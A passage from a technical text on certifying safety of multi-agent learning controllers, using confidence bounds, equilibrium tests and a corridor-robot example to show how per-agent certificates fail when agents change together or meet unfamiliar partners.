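√( ln(2m/β) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 rollouts and β = 0.05, certifying ten agents instead of one widens the margin only from 4.3 to 5.5 percentage points.

The paper covers eight tasks, with five training runs per method, and reports the most successful agent for each task. In seven tasks, that agent's average confidence interval was above the required probability. In the eighth, an agent had to collect an apple without being hit by another player's beam in at least 80% of runs. It succeeded in 81.7%, but the interval ran from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the result doesn't certify that the agent meets the requirement. These figures are averages over five separately trained teams, so they don't certify any individual team.

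Adalat and colleagues emphasise that reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the agents meet their requirements. To test whether a team has reached one, they let each agent in turn resume training while the others stay frozen. In the apple task, the resulting gains added up to 20.6 percentage points, so at least one agent would have a reason to change if learning continued. Small gains don't prove an equilibrium, because longer training might find larger ones.

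*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents an algorithm that certifies the equilibrium itself. The algorithm explores a game with unknown transition probabilities, then either returns an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff or certifies that no exact equilibrium exists. The guarantee covers payoffs, so it ensures safety only to the extent that the payoffs reflect it.

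### When every agent keeps learning

Suppose ten agents continue to learn after certification, and each one's action distribution changes by at most 0.001 in total variation in any state. Over 200 steps, the bound on the shift in the joint rollout distribution is

10 · 200 · 0.001 = 2,

which says nothing, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The sharper form, 1 − 0.999^2000, is 0.86 and hardly more useful.

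Certificates issued separately for each agent can fail completely when the agents change at the same time. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a corridor pass safely if both keep to their own right or both to their own left. At first, robot A keeps right and robot B keeps left, so they collide. Their engineers retrain each robot against a frozen copy of the other, and A switches to the left while B switches to the right. Each new controller completes 1,375 runs with the other robot's old controller without a collision. When the engineers deploy both updates together, the robots collide again.

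A's certificate would have been valid if A alone had changed. Freezing the partners therefore restores the guarantee, but the agents then have to take turns learning, and each update requires a new test.

Recertifying in rounds usually takes less testing. All the agents can learn at once in a simulator, provided the engineer then freezes the whole team, tests it on fresh joint rollouts and deploys all the updates together. With daily updates, ε = 0.01, β = 10^-6 and β divided as for repeated retraining, the test on day 365 needs 2,549 runs without a violation. The deployed agents must not learn between rounds, which is hard to enforce if they belong to different companies.

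Limiting how fast the agents change avoids retesting, but the limit has to be strict. To add at most 0.01 to ε in the example above, each agent's action distribution may change by only 0.000005 in any state. The limit can be looser when each agent's next state has its own independent, normally distributed disturbance and learning only shifts the mean. In that case, if the distribution of each agent's next state changes by 0.001, the Kullback–Leibler bound used earlier for a single controller limits the total variation distance to 0.056 instead of 2. The bound grows in proportion to the total shift, so ten such updates in the same direction would raise it to 0.56.

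### Partners the agent has never met

An engineer who can't control the other agents can declare a class of partner controllers and a distribution over it. Each test run then starts by drawing a new partner at random, so the partner is part of the scenario. After 1,375 runs without a failure, the certificate puts a 1% upper bound on the probability of failure with a partner drawn from this distribution. As with multi-task tests, running the same 20 partners many times doesn't give independent samples of partners. The test partners also mustn't be the ones the agent trained with.

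The certificate bounds the probability of collision averaged over partners. If 1% of partners keep left, an agent that collides with all of them can still meet ε = 0.01. In a building where half of the robots keep left, the same agent would collide in half of its encounters.

Partners like these can come from the agent's own training program. Training often starts from random weights set by a number called a seed. In the corridor, one seed may produce two robots that keep right, and another seed two that keep left. Both teams can complete 1,375 clean runs, and both certificates are correct. But a robot from one team collides with a robot from the other every time, and neither test sampled that pairing.

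Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the agents reach. Adalat and colleagues note that slight errors in estimated payoffs may change which equilibrium a learning algorithm chooses. When their algorithm can compute several equilibria, it picks the one with the highest total payoff, which may meet fewer of the agents' requirements than another would.

A few training runs give only a loose bound on how often a different convention will appear. Suppose an engineer trains five teams and the last four reach the same convention as the first. The engineer can then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that a new training run reaches a different convention at most 53% of the time. To lower that limit to 5%, the engineer needs 59 training runs after the first, all reaching the same convention as the first.

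*Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for solution sets to uncertain variational inequalities* (2020) gives a guarantee that covers all equilibria, so the agents don't have to know in advance which one they will reach, but they still have to reach the same one. In the corridor, "both keep right" and "both keep left" are equilibria, but it is not an equilibrium if one robot keeps right and the other keeps left.

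The simplest remedy is to set the convention before training, for example by requiring every robot to keep right and counting a run as a failure if any robot doesn't. A robot from a retrained team is then much more likely to be compatible with the old ones, but the certificate for the new team still doesn't cover mixed teams. If old and new robots will share the corridor, the engineer has to test them together.
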